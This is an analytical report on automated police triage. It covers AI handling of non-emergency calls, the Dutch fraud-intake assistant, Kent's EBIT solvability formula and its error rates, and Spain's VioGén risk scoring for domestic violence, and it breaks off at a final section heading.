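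In the minutes of an April 2026 meeting, Westcomm (2026), a regional dispatch centre in Massachusetts, describes a system with a separate workflow for each type of call, such as a noise complaint or a question about a gun licence. The software is meant to transfer the caller to a person at once if it detects a medical emergency, a fire or a threat, or if the caller sounds frustrated, asks for a human or has been misunderstood repeatedly. Dispatchers receive the caller's details and a transcript, so the caller should not have to start again.

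Each of the five communities that Westcomm lists can write its own routing rules, so the same noise complaint could reach a dispatcher in Longmeadow but end with a text message in Ware. That difference may reasonably reflect local priorities, but the towns would be making policing policy through software settings. In August 2026 the centre was preparing to introduce the system in phases, according to Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026).

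Other centres differ mainly in how much they leave to the software. A dispatch centre in Washington State plans to let its assistant take reports of crimes no longer in progress, according to SECOMM's *Aurelian Call Assistant*. In Akron, staff review the details the AI has gathered before officers respond, according to *Ohio Police Department Lets AI Answer Non-Emergency Calls*. Colorado Springs was more cautious. When it tested an agent in April 2026, dispatchers and the vendor's staff monitored it live, and all the usual call-takers stayed at work, according to KRDO's *CSPD tests AI agent on non-emergency calls* (2026). Live monitoring can catch a wrong diversion while the caller is still on the line, but it saves no labour, so a centre is unlikely to continue it after the test.

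### The Dutch fraud assistant

The Dutch police have run an intake assistant for much longer, and its designers have explained its reasoning in detail. It deals with online trade fraud, such as web shops that take payment and send nothing. When it launched in September 2019, the police were receiving 42,000 reports of such fraud a year, and in about 10,000 of them an employee found no crime after studying the report, according to Security Management's *Hulp bij onlineaangifte internetoplichting*. The assistant asks complainants for missing information and then advises them to file the report or to do something else, such as contact a legal help desk.

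Schraagen, Testerink and colleagues (2019), in *Argumentation-driven information extraction for online crime reports*, set out the original design. The complainant describes what happened in their own words. Software picks out facts from the text, and a formal reasoning system uses them to build arguments for and against conclusions. If the facts are not enough, the system asks questions.

Daphne Odekerken, a researcher with the Dutch police and Utrecht University, describes the working version in a chapter of the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Castagna and colleagues, 2023). That version has 43 rules, 7 conclusions to settle, and 30 facts to ask about. The rules are "defeasible", meaning they hold unless there is a good argument against them. In one of her examples, a man has paid for a tuba that never arrived. This suggests a scam, but the postal company may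 have failed to deliver it.

*Estimating Stability for Efficient Argument-based Inquiry* (Odekerken, Borg and Bex, 2020) gives a simplified rule under which a case is fraud if the buyer paid, nothing arrived and the seller used a deceptive trick, such as a fake tracking code. In his description, Tom reports that he paid and nothing came, but he does not mention a trick. Asking about the tracking code is worthwhile because the answer could change the advice.

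The system stops asking when no possible answer could change the advice, a condition that the researchers call stability. Let K be the facts it has so far and Q all the facts it could obtain. It considers every consistent set K′ that contains K and lies within Q (K ⊆ K′ ⊆ Q), meaning every way in which the rest of the conversation might go. In each of these, the claim "this is fraud" has one of four statuses:

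- **Unsatisfiable:** there is no argument for the claim.
- **Defended:** an argument for it survives every counterargument.
- **Out:** accepted counterarguments defeat every argument for it.
- **Blocked:** the arguments conflict and nothing settles the conflict.

The claim is stable if it has the same status in every K′. The conversation ends once all seven conclusions are stable. Until then, the system follows an order that experts fixed in advance and asks the first question that could still matter.

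Checking every possible continuation can take too long, because each extra yes-or-no question can double the number of continuations. *Approximating Stability for Applied Argument-based Inquiry* (Odekerken, Bex and colleagues, 2022) shows that the problem is coNP-complete, so there is probably no method that is both exact and fast for every case. The paper uses a faster approximation, which sometimes fails to notice that a claim is already stable but never declares an unstable claim stable. This seems the right trade-off for police intake, because the complainant may have to answer a needless question but the system will not stop while a relevant answer is outstanding.

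This guarantee covers only the reasoning. If Tom misunderstands a question, or the software misreads his account, the advice can be consistently wrong. Victims of a new type of scam that the rules do not cover would also get bad advice every time. Still, an inspector could read all 43 rules in an afternoon and find the one that produced a given result, which is hardly possible with a large language model.

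Complainants can also file a report whatever the assistant recommends, according to the Dutch government's algorithm register. The register's entry for the assistant was last changed in November 2025, and its impact assessment field is empty.

Utrecht University's *ALGOPOL* (2021) reports that 72% of the people whom the assistant advised not to file a report filed one anyway. Esther Nieuwenhuizen, a doctoral researcher, rewrote the advice to give a reason specific to the case, for example that the police list the web shop as trustworthy or that the buyer has not waited long enough. In her experiment, 9.4% of those who received such a reason filed against the advice. The two percentages are not really comparable, since the first describes people who believed they had lost money and the second comes from an experiment.

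A later paper, *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025), tested a mock version of the assistant in two representative surveys, with 717 and 1,005 participants. Explanations of any kind increased trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. The paper suggests that people may respond to the effort of explaining, whatever the explanation contains.

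The finding is a little worrying for a triage tool, because a persuasive explanation can spare people a pointless report but can also discourage real victims from reporting when the advice is wrong. The 72% who filed anyway took up police time, but they also gave the police a chance to discover where the assistant was wrong. Before a force makes its advice more convincing, it should find out how many of those people had been defrauded.

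### Contacts that leave no record

When an assessor wrongly closes a report, the record remains and a supervisor or inspector can reopen it. But if routing software sends a caller to the council, or the caller gives up halfway through a chat, there may be no crime record. Later checks on closed reports, including random audits, cannot find such a case because they start from the records. The force's figures may improve because it has fewer reports and shorter queues.

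Forces lost reports before they had this software, because callers hung up after a long wait and handlers sometimes sent people to the wrong place. A system that removes four million misdirected calls from the queue might reduce the total number of reports lost, even if it wrongly diverts some callers itself. To find out, a force would have to count the reports lost to hang-ups and to misdirection, both before and after it introduces the system.

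That requires a log of contacts that is separate from the crime records and covers everyone who got in touch. At a minimum, it should hold the following:

| Logged item | Use |
|---|---|
| Every contact, with the step at which it ended | Finding questions that make people give up |
| The recording or chat, and the software's transcript | Checking whether the software misheard |
| The chosen category, the runner-up and the confidence in each | Picking out close calls for review |
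| Follow-up questions, answers, and whether the person accepted the category | Separating the software's mistakes from the caller's |
| The version of the software, its rules and its cut-off | Tracing everyone whom a faulty version affected |
| Where the contact went, and whether that body took it on | Finding people whom both services turned away |
| The draft report before and after staff changed it | Seeing what the software leaves out |

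With such a log, a force can look for people who were diverted, then rang again within a week and had a crime recorded. This test is easy to run, but it will understate the problem because some victims who are turned away never ring back. Someone should also listen to a sample of diverted calls, focusing on categories such as noise complaints that can conceal violence.

In April 2026, the Westcomm centre had yet to decide how to document calls and how long to keep the records. It was also considering whether calls handled entirely by the AI should count towards "assessments", presumably the member communities' fees. Keeping recordings of everyone who rings about a towed car intrudes on their privacy, so a centre might reasonably delete most of them after a few months. If it deletes them after a few days, a caller who rings back to say that nobody came will be unable to prove that they rang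 before.

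## Screening reports by the chance of solving them

In January 2018, Kent Police began using the Evidence-Based Investigative Tool (EBIT) across the county to help decide which recorded crimes to investigate further. Like the burglary scoring sheet of the 1970s, EBIT scores how likely a crime is to be solved. Its designers published the formula, so anyone can work out how a given report would score. McFadzien, Pughsley and colleagues describe how they built the tool, tested it and tracked its first six months of use in *The Evidence-Based Investigative Tool (EBIT)* (2020).

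### Which reports the tool scores

EBIT has a separate model for each type of crime. The published model covers minor assaults and public order offences, such as threatening behaviour. Across England and Wales, the number of these offences recorded had doubled in five years, mainly because the recording rules had changed, while the number that ended in a charge or caution had stayed almost the same. These offences also take a lot of work to investigate, because the people involved have usually met face to face and an officer often has to arrest and interview someone.

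The model excludes domestic abuse, hate crime, assaults on police officers and any assault that warrants a more serious charge than common assault. HMICFRS's *Kent PEEL 2018*, an inspection of the force, adds that Kent applied EBIT to four crime types and did not use it if the victim was vulnerable, in which case an officer always investigated.

These exclusions only work if someone recognises that a case should be excluded. When the researchers drew cases to build the model, they had to replace 97, 81 because the assault was too serious and 16 because the victim was a police officer. About one in 14 of the cases drawn was too serious for the tool, despite coming from the right offence categories. In daily use, staff have to spot such cases from a short early account.

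An eligible report goes through these steps:

1. A member of staff in the control room reviews the preliminary investigation at a desk and answers eight questions about the evidence.
2. The software calculates a score between 0 and 1. If the score reaches the cut-off of 0.5, the software advises allocating the case.
3. If the score is lower, the software asks a set of public-interest questions.
4. If the answers raise no concern, the software advises filing the report. Otherwise it sends the case to a supervisor, who can order an investigation, refer the victim to another service or close the case.

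The public-interest questions cover whether the victim has a warning marker from earlier crimes, has been a victim of the same suspect before, or has been a victim of any crime in the past 12 months. They also cover whether the victim qualifies for an enhanced service under the Victims' Code and whether there was a position of trust between victim and suspect. If there is a named suspect, staff must check for a criminal history and for current bail or prison licence. Some answers trigger a review on their own, while others do so only in pairs. Experienced Kent officers wrote the questions, and the scoring is based on their judgement rather than statistics.

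The software stores the solvability score but does not show it to the person answering the questions. The paper does not say why. Hiding the score probably makes it harder to get a case past the threshold by changing an answer, although a determined user could work it out from the published formula. The user also cannot tell a hopeless case from one that narrowly missed the threshold. Supervisors are meant to weigh the score alongside the victim's circumstances, so presumably they can see it. But a low-scoring report that raises no public-interest concern is closed on the basis of one person's answers and the software's advice, without reaching a supervisor.

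### Eight factors and their weights

Kent had 24,014 cases in these offence categories in 2016, and police solved 2,804 of them. The researchers took random samples of 482 solved and 522 unsolved cases. Experienced detectives read the files and recorded only what the police had known by the end of the preliminary investigation. The researchers then used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, to estimate how much each fact changed the odds of solving a case.

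They kept eight factors:

| Factor | Weight | Multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Named suspect | 3.464 | 32 |
| Victim supports prosecution | 2.387 | 10.9 |
| Forensic evidence | 1.904 | 6.7 |
| Reported within 28 days | 1.606 | 5.0 |
| Evidence from a police officer | 1.413 | 4.1 |
| CCTV evidence | 0.676 | 2.0 |
| Link to other cases | 0.629 | 1.9 |
| Cooperative witness | 0.380 | 1.5 |

To score a report, the software starts at −6.758 and adds the weight of each factor that is present. The total, L, is the log-odds, meaning the natural logarithm of the odds of a detection. The software then converts it to a score between 0 and 1:

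score = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

Some of these weights are much less certain than others. Forensic evidence multiplies the odds by an estimated 6.7, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2 to 39, presumably because few minor assaults produce such evidence.

Whether the victim had been drinking and who had reported the crime also helped to predict detection, but the researchers left both out to protect the tool's legitimacy. Drinking by the victim roughly halved the odds of detection, although this result narrowly missed statistical significance. McFadzien and colleagues called it "highly unpalatable" to treat drunk victims differently from sober ones, or to favour information from some informants over others.

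Leaving out the victim's drinking seems right, since a victim who had been drinking has as good a claim on the police as anyone else. But this does not fully remove its influence. If drunk victims are less able to name their attacker, their reports will still tend to score low. The final formula also leaves out the suspect's drinking, although it roughly doubled the odds and was clearly statistically significant. The paper gives no reason for this.

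### Working out a score

Suppose a woman reports that a former colleague slapped her the day before, and she wants him prosecuted. There is no other evidence. Her report has three of the eight factors, so L = −6.758 + 3.464 + 2.387 + 1.606 = 0.699, and the score is 0.67. The software would advise allocating the report.

Small changes to the case can reverse that advice:

| Report | L | Score |
|---|---|---|
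| Prompt, named suspect, victim supports prosecution | 0.699 | 0.67 |
| The same, but reported after 28 days | −0.907 | 0.29 |
| Prompt, named suspect, no victim support | −1.688 | 0.16 |
| The same, with CCTV and a witness | −0.632 | 0.35 |
| Prompt, victim support, CCTV and a witness, but no named suspect | −1.709 | 0.15 |

If the woman is unsure about going to court, her report's score drops from 0.67 to 0.16, and even a video of the slap and a willing witness would not bring it back above the cut-off. Her case would then depend on the public-interest questions.

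The punch outside the pub, in the last row, scores only 0.15 because nobody knows the attacker's name. It would score 0.85 if someone watched the footage and recognised him. But watching the footage is part of the investigation, and the score is supposed to help the force decide whether to investigate. The score depends on whether the police already have the name, which is what the victim wants them to find out.

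### Why 0.67 does not mean two chances in three

EBIT's scores, which range from 0 to 1, are much too high to read as probabilities that a case will be solved. Solved cases made up 48% of the sample that the researchers used to build the model, but only 12% of the cases they drew it from. Oversampling solved cases was sensible, because a simple random sample of 1,004 cases would have contained only about 117 of them. However, oversampling makes solved cases look far more common than they are, which raises every score.

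The published counts are enough to correct for this. McFadzien and colleagues do not make the correction, so the figures that follow are a new calculation. The log-odds of a detection were ln(482/522) = −0.08 in the sample and ln(2,804/21,210) = −2.02 among all the cases. Subtracting the difference, 1.94, from L gives an estimate of the real log-odds. For the woman with a named suspect, L falls from 0.70 to −1.24, which gives a chance of about 0.22.

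The same correction turns the cut-off of 0.5 into about 0.125, or a one-in-eight chance of being solved. Kent was therefore allocating cases that it would probably not solve, a more generous policy than "0.5" suggests. The correction does not change the order of the cases, but it matters when someone uses the score to explain a decision, such as when a supervisor tells a victim that her case has a two-thirds chance of being solved.

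### Twenty-six missed cases

The researchers tested the formula on another 931 cases from 2016, this time with solved and unsolved cases in roughly their natural proportions.

| | Solved | Not solved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5 or above: allocate** | 113 | 176 | 289 |
| **Below 0.5: rank low** | 26 | 616 | 642 |
| **Total** | 139 | 792 | 931 |

The abstract reports "only 3% false negatives". There were 26 missed cases, and whether that is a good result depends on what they are a percentage of:

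- 2.8% of all 931 cases
- 4.0% of the 642 cases ranked low
- 18.7% of the 139 cases that the police actually solved

All three percentages are correct. About one low-ranked report in 25 (4%) would have been solved, which is the figure a supervisor needs when handling such a report. For a chief constable who wants to know how many detections the force would give up, the relevant figure is 18.7%, or nearly one in five.

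The 2.8% is the least useful figure, because it will look small for any crime that the police rarely solve. If Kent had filed all 931 reports unread, it would have solved nothing, yet the 139 cases it missed would have been only 15% of the total.

The paper also calculates its false-negative rate inconsistently. It gives a rate of 13% for the sample used to build the model, where the model missed 63 cases. Those are 6% of all 1,004 cases, so the 13% cannot be a share of all cases. As a share of solved cases, the rate rose from 13% in the original sample to 19% in the test. Models usually do worse on new cases, but a reader who compares the published 13% and 2.8% would think that the model had improved. The abstract also states that the model correctly forecast 97% of the cases that would not be solved. By the paper's own counts, it ranked 616 of those 792 cases low, or 78%.

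Olphin, Bandyopadhyay and Banerjee (2019), in *Solving burglary offences*, had already noticed a similar problem in John Eck's test of the old burglary sheet, which wrongly filed 6% of cases. They pointed out that some forces solve only about 11% of burglaries. If such a force wrongly filed 6 in every 100, it could lose more than half of its detections.

Overall accuracy is no better as a measure. EBIT was right about 78% of the test cases, while filing every case would have been right about 85% of the time. Comparing the tool with chance is fairer. A random selection of 289 of the 931 cases would have included about 43 of the 139 solvable ones. EBIT's selection included 113, so the tool can clearly separate promising cases from unpromising ones.

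### From the test to live use

In the first six months of 2018, Kent's staff used EBIT on 7,947 cases. The tool allocated 3,427 of them (43%), compared with 31% in the test. The police solved 175 of the allocated cases (5.1%), compared with 39% in the test.

McFadzien and colleagues report both results but do not explain the gap, which is too large to have been caused by the tool's missed cases. At the 2016 rate, the police would have solved about 930 of these cases. To cause such a fall, the tool would have had to rank most of the solvable cases low, but McFadzien and colleagues report that only a small number of the cases the tool did not allocate were later solved.

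The live cases may have been harder to solve than the 2016 cases. An officer who has already arrested someone at the scene may have no reason to send the case for a desk review, so the cases that were easiest to solve may have bypassed the tool. The 2016 data probably included such cases, because Kent's list of exclusions has no rule removing cases solved during the initial investigation. Olphin and colleagues did exclude burglaries solved at that stage. The number of cases fits this explanation, since half a year at the 2016 rate would have brought about 12,000 cases and the tool handled fewer than 8,000.

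Victims may also have changed their minds by the time an officer rings. The tool records at the start whether they support a prosecution, and the call may not come for weeks. HMICFRS found that Kent closed 26.4% of all its crimes in 2017/18 because the victim did not support action, up from 23.4% the year before.

A third possibility is that the answers were less accurate. Experienced detectives coded the research cases from complete files, whereas control-room staff had to answer when the case was new. If staff ticked "named suspect" for a nickname or a guess, more cases would pass the cut-off and a smaller share of them would be solved. The investigations may also have been worse, since inspectors found that some Kent officers and teams had excessive workloads. The published figures are not enough to separate these causes.

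The ranking was partly accurate in live use. Solved cases had an average score of 0.84, against 0.76 for allocated cases that stayed unsolved, and the highest-scoring quarter of allocated cases were 2.7 times as likely to be solved as the lowest-scoring quarter. But even among cases that scored above 0.9, the detection rate was only somewhat over 10%, whereas a score of 0.9 should mean a chance of about 56% after correction for oversampling. The scores were therefore a poor guide to the actual chance of success, and officers carried out about 19 unsuccessful investigations for each detection.

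### Models for other crimes

Kent's paper says that EBIT is substantially more accurate than professional judgement, but it does not test the two on the same cases. *Solving Violent Crime* (Olphin, 2015) compares a statistical model with the screening tool that West Midlands Police already used, which rested on officers' experience and intuition. Olphin took 29,105 violent offences that the force recorded between March 2012 and December 2013, built the model on half of them, and compared it with the existing tool on the other half.

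The model was right about 64% of the time. This was 11.62 percentage points higher than the old tool, which must therefore have been right about 52% of the time. The gain also appears as 22%, which is relative to the old tool's accuracy. This is a real improvement, but the model is still wrong in about one case in three, so a supervisor could reasonably disagree with it in many cases.

Olphin identified 25 factors that pointed towards a solution and 13 that pointed away from one. Some changed direction depending on whether the police had information about a suspect. EBIT's formula cannot reflect this, because it gives each factor the same weight in every case.

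Sharp (2016), in *Pickpocketing on the Railway*, analysed 36,260 thefts over five years and found that British Transport Police staff sent 90.6% to a detective, although only about 5% led to a successful outcome. A statistical model would have sent 29.8%. Sharp gives the model's accuracy as 74.7%, against 14.4% for existing practice, but any force that investigates nearly everything and solves very little will score badly on this measure.

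Sharp also found no significant relationship between how much work detectives did on a pickpocketing and whether they solved it. In 1983, Eck proposed that cases fall into three groups: some are solved with almost no work, some need work to be solved, and some will stay unsolved whatever anyone does. Detectives make a difference only in the second group, but a solvability model also gives high scores to the first. Eck's evidence on burglary and robbery suggested that the second group exists, but Sharp's suggests that it may be very small for pickpocketing.

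The fullest British study of burglary solvability comes from the University of Birmingham and uses data from an unnamed police force. Olphin and colleagues examined 253 variables in 9,655 burglaries from about three years. They coded 68 of the variables by hand from officers' notes, because the force's databases did not hold them. A computer search for "no CCTV" would have misclassified a note saying that the burgled house had no camera but one across the road showed the offenders. About half of the 40 solvability factors they found came from the notes. The factors included some that the designers of older police systems had not foreseen, such as the online username on a stolen games console.

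Markers of a victim's vulnerability did not predict whether the police would solve a burglary. Olphin and colleagues suggested that forces might do better to spend time on security advice and support for vulnerable victims than on investigations that will fail. With Kent's tool, by contrast, signs of vulnerability can get a low-scoring report a second look.

Norfolk Constabulary has also tested a burglary tool that used 29 factors. The Birmingham regression had 29 terms too, and the paper on it refers to the force that supplied the data as "the Constabulary", so the two may be related, but this is only a guess. Norfolk does not appear to have published error rates for its trial, so it is hard to say whether the tool worked.

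### Setting a cut-off

McFadzien and colleagues plotted the results for every cut-off between 0 and 1 so that senior officers could weigh missed detections against the staff they had. Kent went live with the default of 0.5, which has no special meaning because of the oversampling, and kept the option of changing it later.

A force can choose its cut-off by deciding how much worse a missed case is than a needless allocation. If it is k times as bad, the force should allocate any case whose real chance of detection is above 1/(1 + k). On the 2016 data, Kent's cut-off of 0.5 corresponded to a real chance of about one in eight, which implies that k is about 7, whether or not anyone in Kent thought about it in those terms.

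The burglary study shows the trade-off in cases instead of scores. Olphin and colleagues tested a cautious cut-off and a stricter one:

| Model | Cases allocated | Solvable cases allocated |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary, cautious cut-off | 65% | 93% |
| Burglary, stricter cut-off | 53% | 87% |
| Kent assaults, test sample | 31% | 81% |

If the force used the stricter cut-off instead of the cautious one, it would file another 554 of the 4,527 burglaries in the comparison. The police had solved 34 of these and not the other 520, so the force would avoid about 15 fruitless investigations for each successful one it gave up. Some chief constables would accept that over the objections of some burglary victims. Olphin and colleagues said that the police should make this choice rather than the researchers, and that forces could be more cautious with more harmful crimes.

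Kent's model looks more selective, perhaps partly because its sample included many easy cases, such as those solved at the start. The burglary data left those cases out, and the researchers planned to allocate any case with an arrest automatically.

A force should also check how many reports share the same score. EBIT asks eight yes-or-no questions, so it can produce at most 256 different scores, and many reports have the same answers. In the live data, almost 1,200 cases, about a third of all those allocated, scored exactly 0.67 because they had a willing victim, a named suspect and nothing else. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.65 would have changed fairly little by comparison, but a small further rise to 0.68 would have filed all of these cases. The force would then have had to tell the victims that the police would not speak to the person they had named.

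An inspector can question the choice of cut-off if the force has recorded who made it, when, and which error rates they had seen. When the cut-off is a default that nobody changed, it is hard to say who made the decision.

### Which forces use these tools

According to its *Research and Consultancy* page, the Cambridge Centre for Evidence-Based Policing has built crime triage algorithms for four forces: Kent, Dyfed-Powys, West Yorkshire, and Avon and Somerset. Each algorithm uses the force's own data. Gibbons also reports in *Algorithms help forces to focus resources* that Dyfed-Powys adopted EBIT.

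The Police and Crime Commissioner for Dyfed Powys Police's *Specification Schedule*, issued to potential suppliers, is more direct than Kent's paper. It specifies software that scores each case and leads to a decision either to continue or, if a positive outcome is unlikely, to "finalise without investigation". Its aims include a significant reduction in the number of investigations. A force that buys software for that purpose will find it hard to allocate more cases later, even if the tool turns out to miss too many solvable ones.

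It is less clear which forces still use these tools. The company's page describes what it has built, but it is undated and doesn't show which tools are still running. Avon and Somerset has a *Deployment and crime allocation policy* that covers when staff may file a report at source, but having such a policy does not show that software scores the reports.

Kent Police's *Force Management Statement 2026* (2026) describes an Investigation Management Unit that assesses reports for risk, vulnerability and investigative opportunities before allocating or filing them. The description does not mention EBIT, so it is unclear whether the unit uses it. The unit recorded 153,359 crimes in 2025/26, and its desktop team handled about 1,170 investigations a month. Kent plans to automate the linking of records, messages to victims and "selected outcomes", and expects to need fewer staff as a result. It says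 people will keep their professional judgement and accountability, but does not say which outcomes it will automate. If they include filing reports, Kent would be moving from software that advises staff towards software that closes some cases by itself.

Sayer, Polajnar and Spence (2025) write in *RUDI* that police forces are developing algorithms in an exploratory way because they have no national guidance for doing so.

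Most fraud victims in England and Wales report to a national service run by the City of London Police. This service, Report Fraud, replaced Action Fraud. Under Action Fraud, software linked reports that shared details such as a bank account or telephone number, and staff looked for cases with enough leads to send to a local force. This screened reports by solvability in a broad sense. The City of London Police does not appear to have published a formula or cut-off for Report Fraud, so the new service may not score each report as Kent did.

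### The case for the tool, and the victims' side

McFadzien and colleagues argue that it is in the public interest for police to spend less time on crimes that cause relatively little harm and seldom lead to a detection. They also argue that EBIT is fairer, because the same answers lead to the same advice wherever in Kent the victim lives and whoever reads the report. An outsider can also audit the criteria. They describe EBIT as a tool to advise experienced staff, not replace them.

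The Cambridge Centre for Evidence-Based Policing adds that early triage lets police be honest with victims. If a force will not solve a case, it can say so at once and offer support, instead of leaving the victim to wait months for the same answer. This is a good argument if forces actually tell victims early.

The people making this case have an interest in it. McFadzien worked for the centre, which sells the tool as part of its consultancy, and the other three authors were Kent officers, one of them the chief constable. They disclosed the formula and the counts, so others can check their percentages. McFadzien and Sherman (2021) later ran a randomised check, reported in *Hold them or fold them*, and found that very few of the cases the tool would have filed were solvable.

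Victims' advocates can object first to how much weight EBIT gives to whether the victim supports a prosecution. A victim may hesitate because she is frightened or because nobody has explained what would happen next. She may feel differently after a visit from a good officer, but EBIT counts her first answer heavily against the case. The weight is also based on past cases from Kent, where HMICFRS found that officers were very likely to close a case if the victim was not fully engaged, sometimes without contacting the suspect. Cases without the victim's support will therefore look unsolvable in that data partly because officers stopped working on them. The inspectors told Kent to pursue suitable cases even without the victim's support, but EBIT ranks such cases much lower.

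In another inspection, HMICFRS found that Kent was missing chances to get results for victims because investigations were poor, officers had not collected evidence, or they had not persevered after a victim withdrew. It said this "lets victims down". These criticisms concern the force's investigations in general, not EBIT, but they show why a low detection rate is weak evidence that a type of case cannot be solved.

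Another objection is that the tool can shift detective work on to the victim. In the live data, most of the solved cases that EBIT had not allocated were ones the police reopened because new evidence came to light, often CCTV or a suspect's name. A victim with time, confidence and a cooperative pub landlord may well be able to supply such evidence, but one who works nights or is afraid to go back to the pub probably cannot. The public-interest questions do not cover these circumstances.

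Kent could meet part of this objection without giving up the tool. It could have someone collect and watch any footage before scoring the case, and ask hesitant victims again after a few days. Both steps would use some of the time the tool is meant to save, but would make the answers behind the score more accurate.

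## Scoring the danger to a victim

Solvability tools estimate whether the police will solve a crime that has already happened. When a woman reports a violent partner, it is usually more urgent to estimate whether he will attack her again. Spanish police have scored that danger with the VioGén system since July 2007. It covers women who report violence by a male partner or former partner anywhere in Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country. By January 2025, police had carried out more than 7.1 million assessments of about 831,500 women.

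The current version, VioGén-2, dates from 30 June 2025, when *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) took effect. The instruction, issued by the Interior Ministry's security department (Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad), cut the risk levels from five to four and specifies what the police must do at each.

### From an interview to a risk level

An assessment goes like this:

1. Officers interview the woman and, where they can, check her account against the man's, and against witnesses, relatives and documents.
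2. An officer, never the victim, fills in a questionnaire, marking each risk indicator as "yes", "no" or "not known".
3. The software adds up the weights of the indicators that are present and converts the total into a level: low, medium, high or extreme.
4. The officer can raise the level because of something the form does not cover, but cannot lower it.
5. The software produces a report for the judge and the prosecutor, listing every answer as well as the level.

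The police must do this before the woman leaves the station, even if she does not want to make a formal complaint. They then have up to 72 hours to correct the answers.

The version introduced in 2019 had 35 indicators, including whether the violence had got worse in the past six months, whether the man abused drugs or alcohol, and whether the woman had told him she meant to leave. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, explains how the designers set the weights for the previous version. They took 3,907 women who had reported violence in the autumn of 2015 and followed them until April 2016, using 60% of the cases to build the model and 40% to test it. They gave extra weight to 13 indicators associated with homicide, such as death threats and the use of weapons.

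In practice, a woman's total could reach about 68 points. Her risk was rated "unappreciated" (negligible) up to 9.4 points, low up to 21.9, medium up to 34.7, high up to 45.3, and extreme above that. The designers wanted the lowest cut-off to miss few cases and the upper levels to include most of the grave ones. They also matched the size of each group to the protection the police could provide, so staffing helped decide where the cut-offs fell. But the cut-offs do not change from day to day, and the number of women rated medium or above has grown from about 3,000 in 2015 to about 17,000 in December 2026. Eticas therefore went too far in concluding that the system gives out only as many "extreme" scores as the police have the resources to handle.

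VioGén-2 does not use machine learning. Its weights and cut-offs stay the same until the ministry changes them, which it may soon do. Ground News' *The new VioGén-2 system will improve risk assessment in gender-based violence* (2026) reports a contract to review and improve the system's instruments.

When a score is a sum of indicators, one that nobody mentions presumably adds nothing, so a rushed interview or a frightened victim will tend to produce a low score. In a 2024 New York Times investigation, republished by The Star, a woman from a village in southern Spain said officers had repeatedly rated her risk as low because she was afraid and ashamed to tell them everything, and knew some of them personally. After she began working with a specialist lawyer, her rating rose to extreme and she got round-the-clock protection.

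### What each level brings

Each level adds measures to those of the levels below it. The case numbers are from Región Digital's *Extremadura registra 3.046 casos activos por violencia de género* (2026), published on 3 December.

| Level | Active cases | Main protection added | Next assessment within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 89,479 (84.0%) | Emergency contacts, safety advice, calls or visits; a request that the man hand in any licensed guns | 60 days if a court order or sentence is in force, otherwise 90 |
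| Medium | 16,115 (15.1%) | Interview in person; occasional patrols at her home, work and children's school; checks that he obeys court orders | 30 days |
| High | 937 (0.9%) | Frequent random surveillance of his movements; a request to prosecutors for a tracking device | 7 days |
| Extreme | 22 (0.02%) | Permanent protection by officers in person; intensive control of his movements | 72 hours |

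The line between low and medium matters most because it determines whether officers look for the man or mainly give the woman advice. Under the instruction, the basic help at the low level is the same guidance, information and assistance any other citizen would get.

The measures are compulsory. If a unit lacks the staff to carry them out, it must tell whoever can assign more and record the problem in VioGén. This rule helps accountability, at least if units follow it, because it leaves a record of rationing that would otherwise be invisible. A police union told the New York Times that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims.

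For the periodic assessments, officers use a second questionnaire about how the case has developed. In cases at medium risk or above, the first periodic assessment must take place within 15 days. If the woman makes a new complaint or the man breaks a court order, officers go back to the full initial form. Officers cannot lower a risk level by hand, so it can come down only through reassessment. The police send the new result to the judge and prosecutor only if the level has risen.

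Officers can stop monitoring a low-risk case if no court measures are in force, they have been in contact with the woman at least once, and the evaluator judges that the conditions for another attack are absent. They can also stop if they have been unable to find her for three months. If a woman at low or medium risk repeatedly refuses protection, officers can make her case inactive as long as no court order is in force. Officers can use their judgement to reduce protection in these decisions, but not when they set the risk level.

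### The level that disappeared

Until 2025, VioGén had a fifth risk level, "unappreciated", below "low". In 2021, 45.3% of the 69,469 active cases were at this level. The ministry abolished it partly because the name was inaccurate, since some of the women assigned to it later suffered serious assaults.

The change seems to have been mostly in the labels. In 2024, 83% of about 92,000 active cases were at the bottom two levels, and in December 2026, 84% were at the new bottom level. But the change also affected the official count of women under police protection. The government used to count a case as having police protection only if the risk was above "unappreciated". Since July 2025, it has counted every active case, according to a note in the Delegación del Gobierno contra la Violencia de Género's *Principales datos sobre violencia de género. Julio 2026* (2026). The count would therefore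 show a big increase between 2024 and 2026 even if officers were doing the same work.

### An override that works in one direction

Officers leave about 95% of VioGén's scores unchanged. Eticas takes this figure from a 2014 study, and officials gave the New York Times the same figure a decade later. Eticas argues that officers have in effect delegated the decision, and that VioGén should therefore count as an automated system and face the stricter scrutiny that Spanish law requires of such systems. The ministry regards it as a tool that makes recommendations. Under the 2025 instruction, the officer makes the final decision, whether or not they agree with the software.

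The 95% acceptance rate is weaker evidence of automation bias than it first appears, because officers should accept a score they have no good reason to doubt and must accept one they think is too high. A more informative test would compare how often men attacked again in cases where officers raised the level and in similar cases where they did not. If the rate were higher in the raised cases, officers' judgement would be adding something to the score, and the ministry might want them to use it more.

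Letting officers raise the risk level but not lower it is a reasonable safeguard if missing a case is much worse than giving needless protection. It also prevents an officer who dislikes a victim or doubts her story from openly lowering her level. However, the same officer fills in the questionnaire and can get a lower level by recording a threat as "not known".

Official statistics suggest that local practice may still affect risk levels. On 31 May 2026, 22% of the Guardia Civil's active cases were rated medium risk or above, against 12% of the National Police's, according to Sistema VioGén's *Datos estadísticos* (2026). The share was 31% in Castellón and 9% in Las Palmas. Both forces and both provinces use the same formula. The cases themselves may differ, and forces may differ in how soon they reassess cases or pass milder ones to local police. But officers may also be asking questions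 and recording answers differently. The ministry could help separate these explanations by publishing, for each force, the first score in each case, the share of answers marked "not known" and how often officers raised the level.

The score can also influence judges, who are supposed to be another check. In 2016, Stefany González Escarraman went to the police near Seville after her husband had punched and choked her. VioGén rated her risk as negligible after an interview of about five hours. The next day a judge refused her a restraining order, citing the score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later. In 2020 her family won a case against the state for failing to assess the risk adequately and protect her.

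### Fifty-five of 98 deaths

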